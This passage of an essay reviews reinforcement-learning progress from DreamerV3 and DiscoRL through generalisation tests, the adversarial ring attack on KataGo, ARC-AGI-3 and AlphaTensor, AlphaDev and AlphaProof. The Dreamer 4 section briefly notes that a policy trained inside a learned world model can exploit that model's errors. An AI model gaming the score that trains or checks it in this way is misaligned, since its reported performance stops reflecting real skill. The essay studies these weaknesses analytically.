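A reward of 1 becomes 0.69 and a reward of 1,000 becomes 6.91, so the larger one still counts for more but doesn't overwhelm training.

With 200 million frames per Atari game, DreamerV3 outperformed MuZero using a fraction of the computation. In the 3D mazes and related tasks, it did better than earlier programs with ten times as much experience. EfficientZero kept its lead in the two-hour Atari test, but it also restarted levels early, which makes the comparison difficult. Performance fell much more when the researchers stopped reconstruction from shaping the model's hidden state than when they stopped rewards and values from doing so. On the two tasks where the researchers varied network size, from 12 million to 400 million weights, larger networks scored higher and needed less practice.

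The best-known result is in Minecraft, a game set in a randomly generated 3D world. Getting a diamond takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and requires obtaining a sequence of 12 items, for example by collecting wood and making tools. Every DreamerV3 agent found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play, using one graphics processor for nine days. An earlier OpenAI program needed recordings of human players and 720 graphics processors for nine days.

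DreamerV3 learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, which is good evidence that RL can discover long sequences of useful actions without human examples. However, *TransDreamerV3* (2025) notes that DreamerV3 succeeds only occasionally and suggests that weak long-term memory may be the reason. The DreamerV3 experiments also modified how blocks are broken, because an agent that picks actions partly at random has trouble holding a key down long enough.

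### Dreamer 4

Dreamer 4 obtained diamonds without practising in Minecraft at all. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it entirely on recorded play, in three stages:

1. A world model learned to predict the next video frame from earlier frames and the player's actions. Only a small part of the video needed a record of the actions.
2. The researchers added a policy that imitates the recorded play and a network that predicts rewards, both of which also receive a description of the task.
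3. The policy practised by RL inside the world model, with a penalty for moving too far from the imitating policy.

Small errors in a predicted frame can build up when the model uses that frame to predict the next one. Dreamer 4 therefore adds a little noise to the earlier frames before each prediction, which makes the model less sensitive to errors in them. The penalty in the third stage probably also helps. A policy trained inside a model can learn to exploit the model's errors, so staying close to the recorded play, where the model has data, is safer.

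Collecting diamonds in Minecraft takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, chosen from the pixels on the screen. Dreamer 4 learned to do it only from recordings. It did substantially better than an earlier OpenAI program that also learned only from recordings, and it used a hundredth of the data. Learning from recordings could be useful in robotics, where practice with a half-trained policy is slow and sometimes dangerous.

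Dreamer 4 is also better suited to reuse than MuZero. Its world model predicts frames instead of values, and the researchers designed it so that the task description can't influence those predictions, which lets the same model serve several tasks in Minecraft. But a new task still needs a reward, and the training recordings must cover the situations that matter for that task.

### DiscoRL

People designed the learning rules behind all of these programs. In Q-learning, for example, they decided that the program should predict future reward and chose the formula for correcting its predictions. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) called it an open question whether a machine could find alternatives to such basic ideas.

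DeepMind's DiscoRL, published in *Nature* in 2025, learns at two levels. At the lower level, agents in many environments use a shared rule to update their policies and predictions from experience. At the upper level, training adjusts the rule so that agents using it collect more reward. According to the abstract reproduced in Briefly's *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, the resulting rule surpassed all existing rules on Atari.

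DeepMind did not specify what the agents' extra predictions should mean. According to *disco rl*, Google DeepMind's web page about the project, the predictions came to contain information about upcoming large rewards and how varied the agent's later choices would be.

A version of the rule called Disco57 averaged 13.86 on Atari, excluding the highest and lowest quarters of the results, on a scale where the human tester's score is 1. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) reports that the rule also worked on benchmarks not used to discover it, including ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and the dungeon game NetHack. Disco103, which was discovered using a more varied set of environments, performed better.

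This transfer is impressive, but only the learning rule transfers. An agent that uses the rule in NetHack still has to learn the game through its own training. DiscoRL is therefore evidence for more general algorithms and for the possibility that compute can improve algorithms.

### Which human inputs remained

| System | Where it practised | Source of the reward | Recorded play |
|---|---|---|---|
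| MuZero | Game simulators | Game result or points | No |
| MuZero for video | Compression software | Formula designed by researchers | No |
| EfficientZero | Atari, two hours per game | Game points | No |
| DreamerV3 | Simulators | Set for each task | No |
| Dreamer 4 | Its own world model | Network trained on the recordings | Yes |

The clearest advance was planning without exact rules. DreamerV3 also removed much of the work of adjusting an algorithm to each new domain, and DiscoRL automated part of algorithm design. These advances support the second premise of the argument from the lineage, that each step removed something people had supplied.

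None of these systems determined its own reward. In the video task, researchers had to design one that balanced quality against size, which took considerable thought. Dreamer 4 predicts rewards with a network, but that network was trained on recordings that already included rewards.

People also still provided the experience, by building an environment or recording play. A program with a learned model needs less experience and can reuse it many times, but the model becomes unreliable when the program plans something unlike the data. To plan well in a new domain, the program first needs data from that domain. In medicine or business, much of that data would have to come from real patients and customers.

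## How agents do on what they were not trained for, 2018–2026

MuZero's learned model was least accurate for actions its policy rarely took. Researchers have looked for a similar weakness in whole agents by giving them levels, opponents and games they had not encountered in training.

### The generalisation gap

The gap is a simple subtraction:

generalisation gap = average score on training levels − average score on unseen levels

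An agent that completes 99% of the levels it practised and 80% of new ones has a gap of 19 percentage points. The new levels must be of the same kind as the old ones, or the gap will partly reflect a difference in difficulty. A small gap alone doesn't show that an agent handles new levels well, since an agent that fails everywhere also has a gap of about zero.

Measuring the gap requires many levels. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a game in which a character runs from the left edge of a level to a coin at the right edge and dies if it touches an obstacle. The coin is the only reward. A program generates each level from a number called a seed. It picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, which influences the number, length and height of the level's sections and how often obstacles appear. The same seed always produces the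 same level, so the researchers could train an agent on exactly 500 levels and test it on others.

They trained each agent for 256 million steps with PPO, the method behind OpenAI Five, regardless of how many levels it had. They compared the small network design from DQN with a deeper one called IMPALA. The table gives the percentage of levels completed:

| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, unseen | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, unseen |
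|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, the small and deeper networks were both nearly perfect in training and failed a third of the new levels, so the deeper network didn't make up for the lack of variety. With 4,000 training levels, the deeper network's success rate on new levels was within two percentage points of its training rate, while the small network needed 16,000. Cobbe and colleagues also tried still larger networks and found diminishing returns.

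The number of levels an agent needs depends on the game. After training on 16,000 randomly generated mazes, the deeper network with added memory still had a gap of about 12 points. The gap disappeared at around 128,000 mazes.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the test to 16 games, known together as Procgen. In almost all of them, agents trained on few levels learned details that were useless on other levels, and they needed as many as 10,000 training levels to do as well on unseen levels as on familiar ones. The researchers also tried networks two and four times as wide, with about 4 and 16 times as many weights. These learned faster and did better on unseen levels. DQN's small network, which had been good enough for Atari, almost completely failed to learn.

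### What Atari scores leave out

Another Procgen experiment trained agents on levels in a fixed order, as researchers do with Atari. Every episode began at the first level and ended when the agent failed. Agents became competent at the first several levels of most games but rarely got past the twentieth. When the researchers then put the levels in random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

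An Atari game starts the same way each time, so an agent can do well by learning to handle a fairly narrow set of situations. This fits DQN's collapse in Asterix when it started from positions that people had reached. An Atari score therefore reflects both skill at the game and familiarity with particular situations, which Procgen separates.

Procgen is still a narrow test, because the unseen levels come from the same generator as the training levels and have the same rules, controls and goal. An agent that scores as well on unseen CoinRun levels as on its training levels may still be useless in another platform game.

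The strong thesis would gain support if the gap shrank steadily as compute grew. In CoinRun, the deeper network narrowed the gap when agents had 500 or more training levels, but not when they had only 100. All the levels came from a generator that people had written. A little extra compute can produce more of these levels, but compute can't produce varied examples of a task for which nobody has written a generator.

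### The attack on KataGo

The board and rules of Go never change, and a program can play as many games as its hardware allows, so it might seem unlikely to face situations its training did not cover. KataGo, the strongest public Go program, learned by self-play much as AlphaZero did. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

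The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and trained only on its own moves, so it learned to exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. Its tree search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The attackers therefore had to be able to run KataGo, but they didn't need access to its weights. The adversary started from random weights and would have lost every game against the finished program, so it first played an early version. Once it won often enough, it moved on to a later version, and eventually to versions that searched more.

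The first adversary won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It beat KataGo without search in 99.9% of games. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing when this could change the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They repeated the training against the patched program and found a much more serious weakness:

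| KataGo's simulations per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|
| None | 100% of 1,048 |
| 4,096 | 95.7% of 1,052 |
| 1 million | 82% of 50 |
| 10 million | 72% of 50 |

The first two rows are for the patched KataGo and the last two for the original. The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players with 4,096 simulations. Ten million simulations take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The adversary searched only 600 positions per move, and training it took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

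The adversary is bad enough at Go that amateurs beat it, but it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Some researchers had expected this circular pattern, like that of rock-paper-scissors, to fade as players became very strong.

### The cyclic weakness

The adversary wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. It often detects the danger only one move before it loses the stones, when it is too late to save them.

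KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggested an explanation in comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A group of stones is captured when it has no liberties, which are the empty points next to it. KataGo's network passes information between neighbouring points, one step per layer, and Wu suspects that it counts liberties by adding up the numbers that arrive along a chain of stones. This works for a chain with ends, but in a ring the count can go round and include the same liberties again, so a ring with six liberties might appear to have twelve. The network would then rate the ring as safe when it is about to be captured.

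According to Wu, large rings of this kind probably occur in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary games. A method that fails only on these rings is therefore correct in nearly every game, so training puts almost no pressure on the network to replace it with a more complicated one. Wu said he was more than 70% confident in the general idea behind this explanation.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned to exploit the weakness by studying the adversary's games. Without help from a computer, he then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap, which would make a human professional nearly certain to beat any opponent. He also beat Leela Zero, another superhuman Go program, when it used 100,000 simulations per move.

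The adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, without having trained against either program. These win rates are low, but a player who loses to amateurs should have no chance against such programs. The weakness is therefore not specific to KataGo's training run.

### Three attempts to fix it

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was to start a small share of self-play games from positions with rings on the board, which KataGo's developers were already doing. For the second, the researchers trained KataGo against an adversary, then the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. The third was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. If the weakness came from passing information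 between neighbouring points, this program should not have had it.

Each defence worked against the attacks that were already known. The researchers then trained new attackers against the defended programs:

| Defence | New attack | Defender's simulations per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 version | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
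| Ring positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, from a fresh attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, from a fresh attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, from the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, which is unrelated to rings, the attacker gets KataGo to sacrifice two stones in a position where the rule against repeating a position then stops KataGo from recapturing a stone.

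The defences did make attacks harder. After nine rounds of training, a fresh attacker could hardly win once KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. But even this version lost 42% of its games to the last attacker, which was trained with about a quarter as much compute. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. People find these variations much alike and about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo had to learn to defend against them almost one at a time.

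The vision transformer result counts against the part of Wu's explanation that depends on the type of network. It doesn't weaken his point about rare positions, because the transformer also learned from self-play and would also have encountered few large rings. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play itself a likely cause. A program that always plays an equally strong opponent that evaluates positions the same way is unlikely to explore positions that both misjudge.

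They suggest two remedies. One is to find attacks with less compute, since the attackers in the nine rounds used 18 times as much as the defender. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents a method called MADRID that searches for situations in which an agent plays badly, without training an adversary. The other is to train with a varied population of opponents, as AlphaStar did. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a fighting game to compare simpler training with two such methods, a league like AlphaStar's and a related method that keeps adding new opponents to a population. Both methods made the agents harder to exploit, but a newly trained opponent still learned to beat every one of them in more than half of its games, and people could beat them fairly consistently by defending and kicking low at the right moment.

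Small games show the problem more clearly because researchers can compute perfect play. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) examined AlphaZero-style agents in Connect Four and in Chomp, a game in which players take bites from a grid. The agents played strongly but kept missing some of the moves that perfect play required. Training with information from a perfect player greatly reduced these failures, but this method can't be used for Go because nobody has a perfect Go player.

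### Does the worst case matter?

According to Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, Wu responded to the attacks by saying that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not in the worst cases. Adam Gleave, who led the research on defences, now calls them "typically superhuman". For someone who uses KataGo to analyse ordinary games, average performance is what matters, because notable games with large rings turn up only every few years in top professional play.

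A defender of KataGo can also point out that the test was very one-sided. The adversary trained against a fixed copy of KataGo and had more practice against it than any human challenger has ever had. A commenter on the LessWrong post observed that someone who could query a perfect simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times might also find a way to beat him.

Magnus Carlsen probably has weak spots, as the Go program KataGo does, but he would notice after a few losses and change his play. A person can explain the ring attack to a novice in a few minutes, and the novice can then defend against it. KataGo trained on many thousands of examples and still lost to slightly different rings. This difference in how people and KataGo learn from experience is more worrying than the weak spot itself.

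Average strength is a good measure when new situations come from the same source as the training data and nobody is choosing them to cause failure. An opponent can force a position that normally occurs in one game in a thousand to occur in every game. A change of task can also make rare situations common. Since general superhuman capability includes tasks outside training, a high average on familiar situations can't establish it.

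### Hide-and-seek

If variety in training closes the gap, training on many tasks is one way to gain generality. Self-play can supply some of this variety. In 2019 OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders earned reward when all of them were out of sight, the seekers earned reward otherwise, and neither team earned reward for using objects.

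The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, and the seekers learned to climb over the walls with ramps. The hiders responded by locking the ramps in place before the search began. The seekers then found that they could stand on a box and ride it to the shelter, which the researchers had not known was possible. The hiders eventually locked every object they weren't using. Each discovery created a new problem for the other team, so the agents faced a series of tasks that no one had designed.

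OpenAI then tested whether these skills transferred by training the agents on five new tasks that involved memory and moving objects. On three of the five, they learned faster and ended with higher scores than agents trained from scratch or agents first trained to explore out of curiosity. On the other two, they had no such advantage. This is a weak result for so much earlier training, especially since the new tasks used the same kinds of objects and the agents had to train again on each one. OpenAI's researchers suspected that the agents had learned skills in a form that was hard to separate and reuse.

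### XLand and AdA

DeepMind went further in 2021 with XLand, a 3D world in which a program generates the landscape, objects, other players and goals. A goal combines simple conditions, such as being near a purple sphere while the opponent can't see the agent. The agent receives the goal as part of its input. DeepMind trained its agents with RL on millions of tasks, adjusting the selection as they learned so that the tasks were neither too easy nor too hard.

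The trained agents made some progress on all the unseen generated tasks except a few that people couldn't do either. They could also take part in hand-designed games that DeepMind had kept out of training, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. When they had no ready solution, they often moved objects around until they achieved the goal. XLand is a harder test than Procgen because the goal itself changes from task to task.

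AdA, which DeepMind introduced in 2023, also had to deal with hidden rules. In its version of XLand, objects can change when they touch, and the agent has to find out how by experiment. For example, the goal might be to hold a yellow cube when there isn't one in the room. Touching a black pyramid to a purple sphere might create one, while other combinations destroy objects the agent needs.

AdA gets several tries at the same task, and it remembers earlier tries even though the room resets after each one. On the first try it might discover which combination makes the cube but run out of time, and on the second it can go straight to the right objects. Its weights don't change during these tries, so it adapts only through its memory. AdA learned how to experiment and use the results through RL over a huge number of tasks. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn.

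AdA improved about as quickly as human players over a few tries at hand-designed tasks it had never seen. Larger networks and longer memories both helped, and large networks benefited most when the pool of training tasks was also large. This agrees with CoinRun, where the deeper network was useful only with enough levels.

AdA is some of the best evidence for the strong thesis because it learned without human examples, handled unseen tasks, and improved with scale. But people designed its space of tasks, all of which took place in rooms with the same physics, a small set of shapes and colours, and rules of one general form. Nothing in these tasks could teach an agent to read, repair an engine or play an unfamiliar card game.

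### Gato, SIMA 2 and Genie 3

DeepMind's Gato, from 2022, covered much more varied tasks. One network with 1.2 billion weights played Atari games, captioned images, chatted and stacked blocks with a robot arm. DeepMind trained it on text, images and 604 control tasks. Gato reached at least half of the expert's score on about three quarters of those tasks.

DeepMind's Gato is a general network that learned by imitating recordings rather than by trial and error. Most of the recordings came from separate RL agents that had each mastered a single task. When DeepMind tested Gato on tasks left out of its training, it needed new demonstrations, and its earlier training helped with some tasks but not with the Atari game Boxing. Training one network in many skills evidently doesn't guarantee that it will combine them into new ones.

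SIMA 2, which DeepMind announced in November 2025, uses a pretrained language model, Gemini, to play commercial 3D games. It sees the screen, follows instructions in ordinary language and acts through a keyboard and mouse. DeepMind first trained it on recordings of human play. It then practised on its own, with Gemini proposing tasks and estimating how well each attempt went. In DeepMind's tests, it succeeded about twice as often as the first SIMA and could carry out instructions in games it had not been trained on.

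DeepMind also placed SIMA 2 in worlds created by Genie 3, a model that turns a text description into a scene users can move through. SIMA 2 could navigate these new worlds and follow instructions in them. If models can generate environments on demand, people may no longer need to build a simulator for every domain. For now, a Genie 3 world stays consistent for only a few minutes and permits a limited range of actions. The way these worlds behave is also learned from video, so an agent could learn to rely on events that would not happen in reality.

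SIMA 2's ability to understand an instruction in an unfamiliar game comes largely from Gemini, which learned from human text and images. XLand's designers had to define what it means for one object to be near another. Gemini had already learned words for that relation and many others.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that measure how well AI systems learn in unfamiliar situations. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026. The player receives no instructions and has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by trial and error. The games have several levels, and later levels add new ideas to those in earlier levels. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the foundation's older puzzles had become vulnerable to overfitting as developers collected training data aimed at them, so the new games emphasise novelty.

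According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people solved all 135 environments without prior knowledge. The scoring depends on how many actions a player needs. For each completed level, the launch version used this formula:

score = (human actions / AI actions)²

The human baseline is the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players. If that person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 20, the AI scores 25%. If the AI needs 100, it scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. At launch the maximum score for a level was 100%, but *VISTA* (2026) describes a later version of the rule that gives up to 115% for using fewer actions than the baseline.

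The best model at launch scored 0.37%, or 0.50% after the foundation rescored the results in April. An AI that finished every level using five times as many actions as the human would have scored 4%, so these models either failed to finish most levels or used far more than five times as many actions.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose slowly at first and then very fast. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, the newsletter writer Alberto gives scores of 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July 2026. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what it remembers between moves, and 99.9% with a different harness.

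On the standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other harness also preserves its earlier reasoning and compresses long histories. The 37-point difference therefore comes mostly from memory. ARC Prize also found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Astra wrote down the rules of each game as logical statements and invented a shorthand for planning. Like AdA, it adapted by experimenting and remembering the results, but it recorded them in writing.

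### How much of the gain is general?

A harness can add knowledge as well as memory. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6, using software built by hand for one known game, scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. This is the same generalisation gap, except that people wrote the specialised part. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, accepts memory settings that any customer can use but not software designed for these games, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

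Such settings had a large effect even before Astra. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning between moves and summarise old material. That is almost five times the official 7.8%, not three times, so OpenAI's starting figure was probably higher than the official one, and the 38.3% may not be directly comparable with Opus 5's 30.2%.

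The early scores may also have understated what models could do. *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated the logic of five ARC-AGI-3 games in short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five, despite a launch score of 0.37%. The copies were inexact because some of the puzzles are spatial, and clearing a level is easier than clearing it efficiently. Still, the result suggests that the model could already discover hidden rules and that much of its difficulty came from seeing and reasoning about the grid. Some of the later progress may therefore be in vision rather than in learning unfamiliar games.

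Developers may also have trained their newer models on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, though there is no evidence that the model trained on the test games themselves. On Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In one Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on puzzles of the same genre.

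These doubts don't fully explain Astra's high score, since the games were designed to be new and Astra usually needed fewer actions than people did. But a model that has practised thousands of similar puzzles is roughly like a CoinRun agent trained on thousands of levels. It can handle new examples very well without being equally good at a different kind of task.

### Where the generality comes from

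The systems with the best ARC-AGI-3 scores all began with pretraining on human-made data. This counts against the strong thesis as a description of how AI has become more general so far. AdA learned to experiment without any human data, but only within the kind of world DeepMind had built for it. Pretrained models can use knowledge of grids, keys, mirrors, logic and earlier games in a new puzzle, and they can write down what they find.

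Pretraining alone doesn't explain the scores, because the models that scored below 1% in March were pretrained too. Larger models, better vision, better memory and more RL are all possible reasons for the improvement. The Decoder considers RL a plausible factor in Opus 5's gain, because RL could reward exploration and self-correction, but Anthropic has not explained the gain. Testing the weak thesis requires comparing the same model with and without RL, and the published scores don't include that comparison.

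The scores don't directly test the strong thesis either. The official leaderboard covers only models available through an API, a connection that lets outside software use a company's model. It would not include an agent like AdA, so the absence of agents trained from scratch is no evidence that they would fail. A fair test would give such an agent and a pretrained model the same unfamiliar games. It would also count the human work behind both, including the design of the agent's practice worlds and the writing of the model's training text.

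## Scientific and mathematical discovery, 2022–2026

Since 2022, researchers have used descendants of AlphaZero to search for new algorithms and proofs. A program can't find these by copying human answers, so they are a good test of whether RL can go beyond human knowledge. Some other AI discoveries from the same years that people often credit to RL and self-play came from different methods, and others came from models whose training is secret.

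### AlphaTensor

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly, especially when they run neural networks. The usual way to multiply two 2 by 2 matrices, with entries a₁ to a₄ and b₁ to b₄, takes eight multiplications:

c₁ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₃

c₂ = a₁b₂ + a₂b₄

c₃ = a₃b₁ + a₄b₃

c₄ = a₃b₂ + a₄b₄

In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that needs only seven. It multiplies sums and differences of entries, then adds each product to some results and subtracts it from others:

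| Multiplication | Add to | Subtract from |
|---|---|---|
| (a₁ + a₄)(b₁ + b₄) | c₁, c₄ | – |
| (a₃ + a₄) b₁ | c₃ | c₄ |
| a₁ (b₂ − b₄) | c₂, c₄ | – |
| a₄ (b₃ − b₁) | c₁, c₃ | – |
| (a₁ + a₂) b₄ | c₂ | c₁ |
| (a₃ − a₁)(b₁ + b₂) | c₄ | – |
| (a₂ − a₄)(b₃ + b₄) | c₁ | – |

The unwanted terms cancel. For example, c₂ is the sum of a₁b₂ − a₁b₄ from the third row and a₁b₄ + a₂b₄ from the fifth, which equals a₁b₂ + a₂b₄. Saving one multiplication matters because a computer can cut a large matrix into four blocks, treat the blocks as entries, and repeat the method inside each block. For two 1,024 by 1,024 matrices, this removes almost three quarters of the multiplications but requires more additions.

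Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the search for faster ways to multiply matrices into a single-player game. The board is a tensor, which for 2 by 2 matrices is a 4 by 4 by 4 cube of numbers, with one axis for the entries of each input matrix and one for the entries of the result. The cube starts with a 1 for each of the eight products that belong in the results and a 0 everywhere else. On each move, the player chooses a multiplication and the results it goes into, and the game subtracts its effect from the cube. The game ends when every number in the cube is zero, which guarantees that the method works for all matrices of that size. The number of moves is the number of multiplications the method uses.

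The usual method takes eight moves, each clearing a single 1. Opening with Strassen's third row clears the 1 for a₁b₂ in c₂ but creates three new non-zero numbers elsewhere, so the cube goes from eight non-zero numbers to ten, which later moves remove. A player has to look ahead because a good move can temporarily add non-zero numbers.

DeepMind's AlphaTensor does this with the same kind of network and tree search as AlphaZero, and it also trains on finished games. It receives −1 for every move and a further penalty if it runs out of moves, so the network's value output estimates how many moves remain. Most interesting sizes allow more than a trillion possible moves, so the search considers only a sample that the network suggests. AlphaTensor also judges a position by its better outcomes instead of the average, because it needs to find a short solution only once.

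AlphaTensor has no opponent, although Fawzi and colleagues call its games self-play. The games vary because the researchers randomly rewrote each problem into about 100,000 equivalent forms. They also generated 5 million practice puzzles by choosing moves at random and adding up their effects, so each had a known solution that didn't come from people. Training on both the puzzles and the real problem worked much better than training on either alone.

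AlphaTensor rediscovered Strassen's method for multiplying matrices and improved on the best known methods for several larger sizes. Its method for multiplying a 4 by 5 matrix by a 5 by 5 matrix takes 76 multiplications, down from the previous record of 80. For 4 by 4 matrices it found a method that takes 47, compared with 49 for Strassen's, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2, in which every number is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. The researchers combined AlphaTensor's methods to improve the records for more than 70 larger sizes. When they added running time to the reward, AlphaTensor found methods suited to a particular chip. ActuIA reports that these are 10–20% faster than the usual methods on large matrices.

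A single network learned all matrix sizes up to 5 by 5 and did better than networks trained on one size each, which shows transfer, though only between versions of one problem. For another kind of multiplication, the researchers noticed a pattern in AlphaTensor's solutions for small sizes and proved that it works for every size, so people made the last step to a general result.

AlphaTensor's design took a lot of specialist work. *Fast Matrix Multiplication Without Tears* (2023) points to its complex network and several training phases, and notes that DeepMind did not report how long the trained program had to run to find its results. Training alone took a week, with 1,600 TPUs used to play the games. AlphaTensor is still one of the clearest cases in which RL from scratch produced new and provably correct knowledge.

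### AlphaDev

AlphaDev applied the same idea to sorting. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes sorting as one of the operations that computers perform trillions of times a day. Programs that sort long lists repeatedly call short routines that sort three, four or five items. AlphaDev built such routines in assembly language, the basic instructions of a processor, adding one instruction per move. It then ran the routine on test lists and received reward for correct output and for a short or fast routine. Like AlphaTensor, AlphaDev used the network and tree search from AlphaZero and had no opponent.

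AlphaDev's routine for sorting three items had 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human version. For five items it had 42 instead of 46, and for four items it matched the human version's length. One saving was possible because an earlier step had already put two of the items in order, so the routine could find the smallest of three items by comparing just two of them.

The routines went into the sorting library of LLVM, a widely used set of programming tools. They made sorting up to 70% faster for lists of five items, but only about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000. Google DeepMind (2023) presented this as surpassing algorithms that engineers had refined over decades. That is true of the short routines, but the library's overall method for sorting long lists did not change. A saving of 1.7% is still valuable in code that runs so often, and the library's users get it without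 changing their own code.

### AlphaProof

Proving a theorem can also be a game if a computer can check every step. People use the programming language Lean to write mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for this. The position is the list of things still to prove, and a move is a tactic, an instruction such as "use induction" or "simplify this expression". Lean rejects a tactic that doesn't apply and otherwise returns the new list, and the player wins when the list is empty.

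The main difficulty in training AlphaProof was a shortage of problems, since people have written far less mathematics in Lean than in ordinary language. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how a version of Gemini translated about a million problems into about 80 million Lean statements, a process called auto-formalisation. Many translations were inaccurate, but they were still precise statements that AlphaProof could practise proving or disproving. AlphaProof had first been trained on text, code and human proofs, and it then learned from its successes on these statements.

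The network and tree search again follow AlphaZero, with a change for tactics that split a problem into parts. A chess player has to find one good move, but someone who splits a proof into two cases has to prove both, so the search has to focus on the harder case.

For very hard problems, AlphaProof does extra training specific to the problem. A language model writes many variants of the problem, and AlphaProof trains on these by RL before returning to the original. For an inequality that must hold for all positive x, y and z, variants might set z to 1, set x equal to y, or use a weaker bound. Proofs of the variants often contain steps that also work in the original. This method takes a lot of compute per problem because most of the training is useful only for that problem.

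At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system, solved the geometry problem. Google DeepMind (2024) announced their combined score of 28 out of 42 points, one short of gold, as a silver-medal performance.

People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, because a translation error, though harmless in a practice problem, could have invalidated a solution here. The systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days for others, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. The result shows that AlphaProof could find very difficult proofs, but not that it could have competed under contest conditions. The two problems that neither system solved were both in combinatorics, which is often awkward to express in Lean.

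Like AlphaTensor, AlphaProof has no opponent, and other systems wrote its practice problems. Later theorem provers that pose their own problems come closer to self-play.

### AlphaEvolve

In May 2025 DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which improves computer programs by evolutionary search. People supply a first program and a second program, the evaluator, that scores it. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

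1. It picks a program that has scored well, and some others as inspiration.
2. Gemini suggests changes to the code.
3. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
4. AlphaEvolve stores the program and its score, and good programs become starting points for later changes.

AlphaEvolve improves a collection of programs while Gemini's weights stay fixed, whereas AlphaTensor's own network improved with practice. AlphaEvolve has no opponent and doesn't set its own tasks. Both systems rely on an automatic score, but in AlphaEvolve a language model trained on human code and text proposes the new programs.

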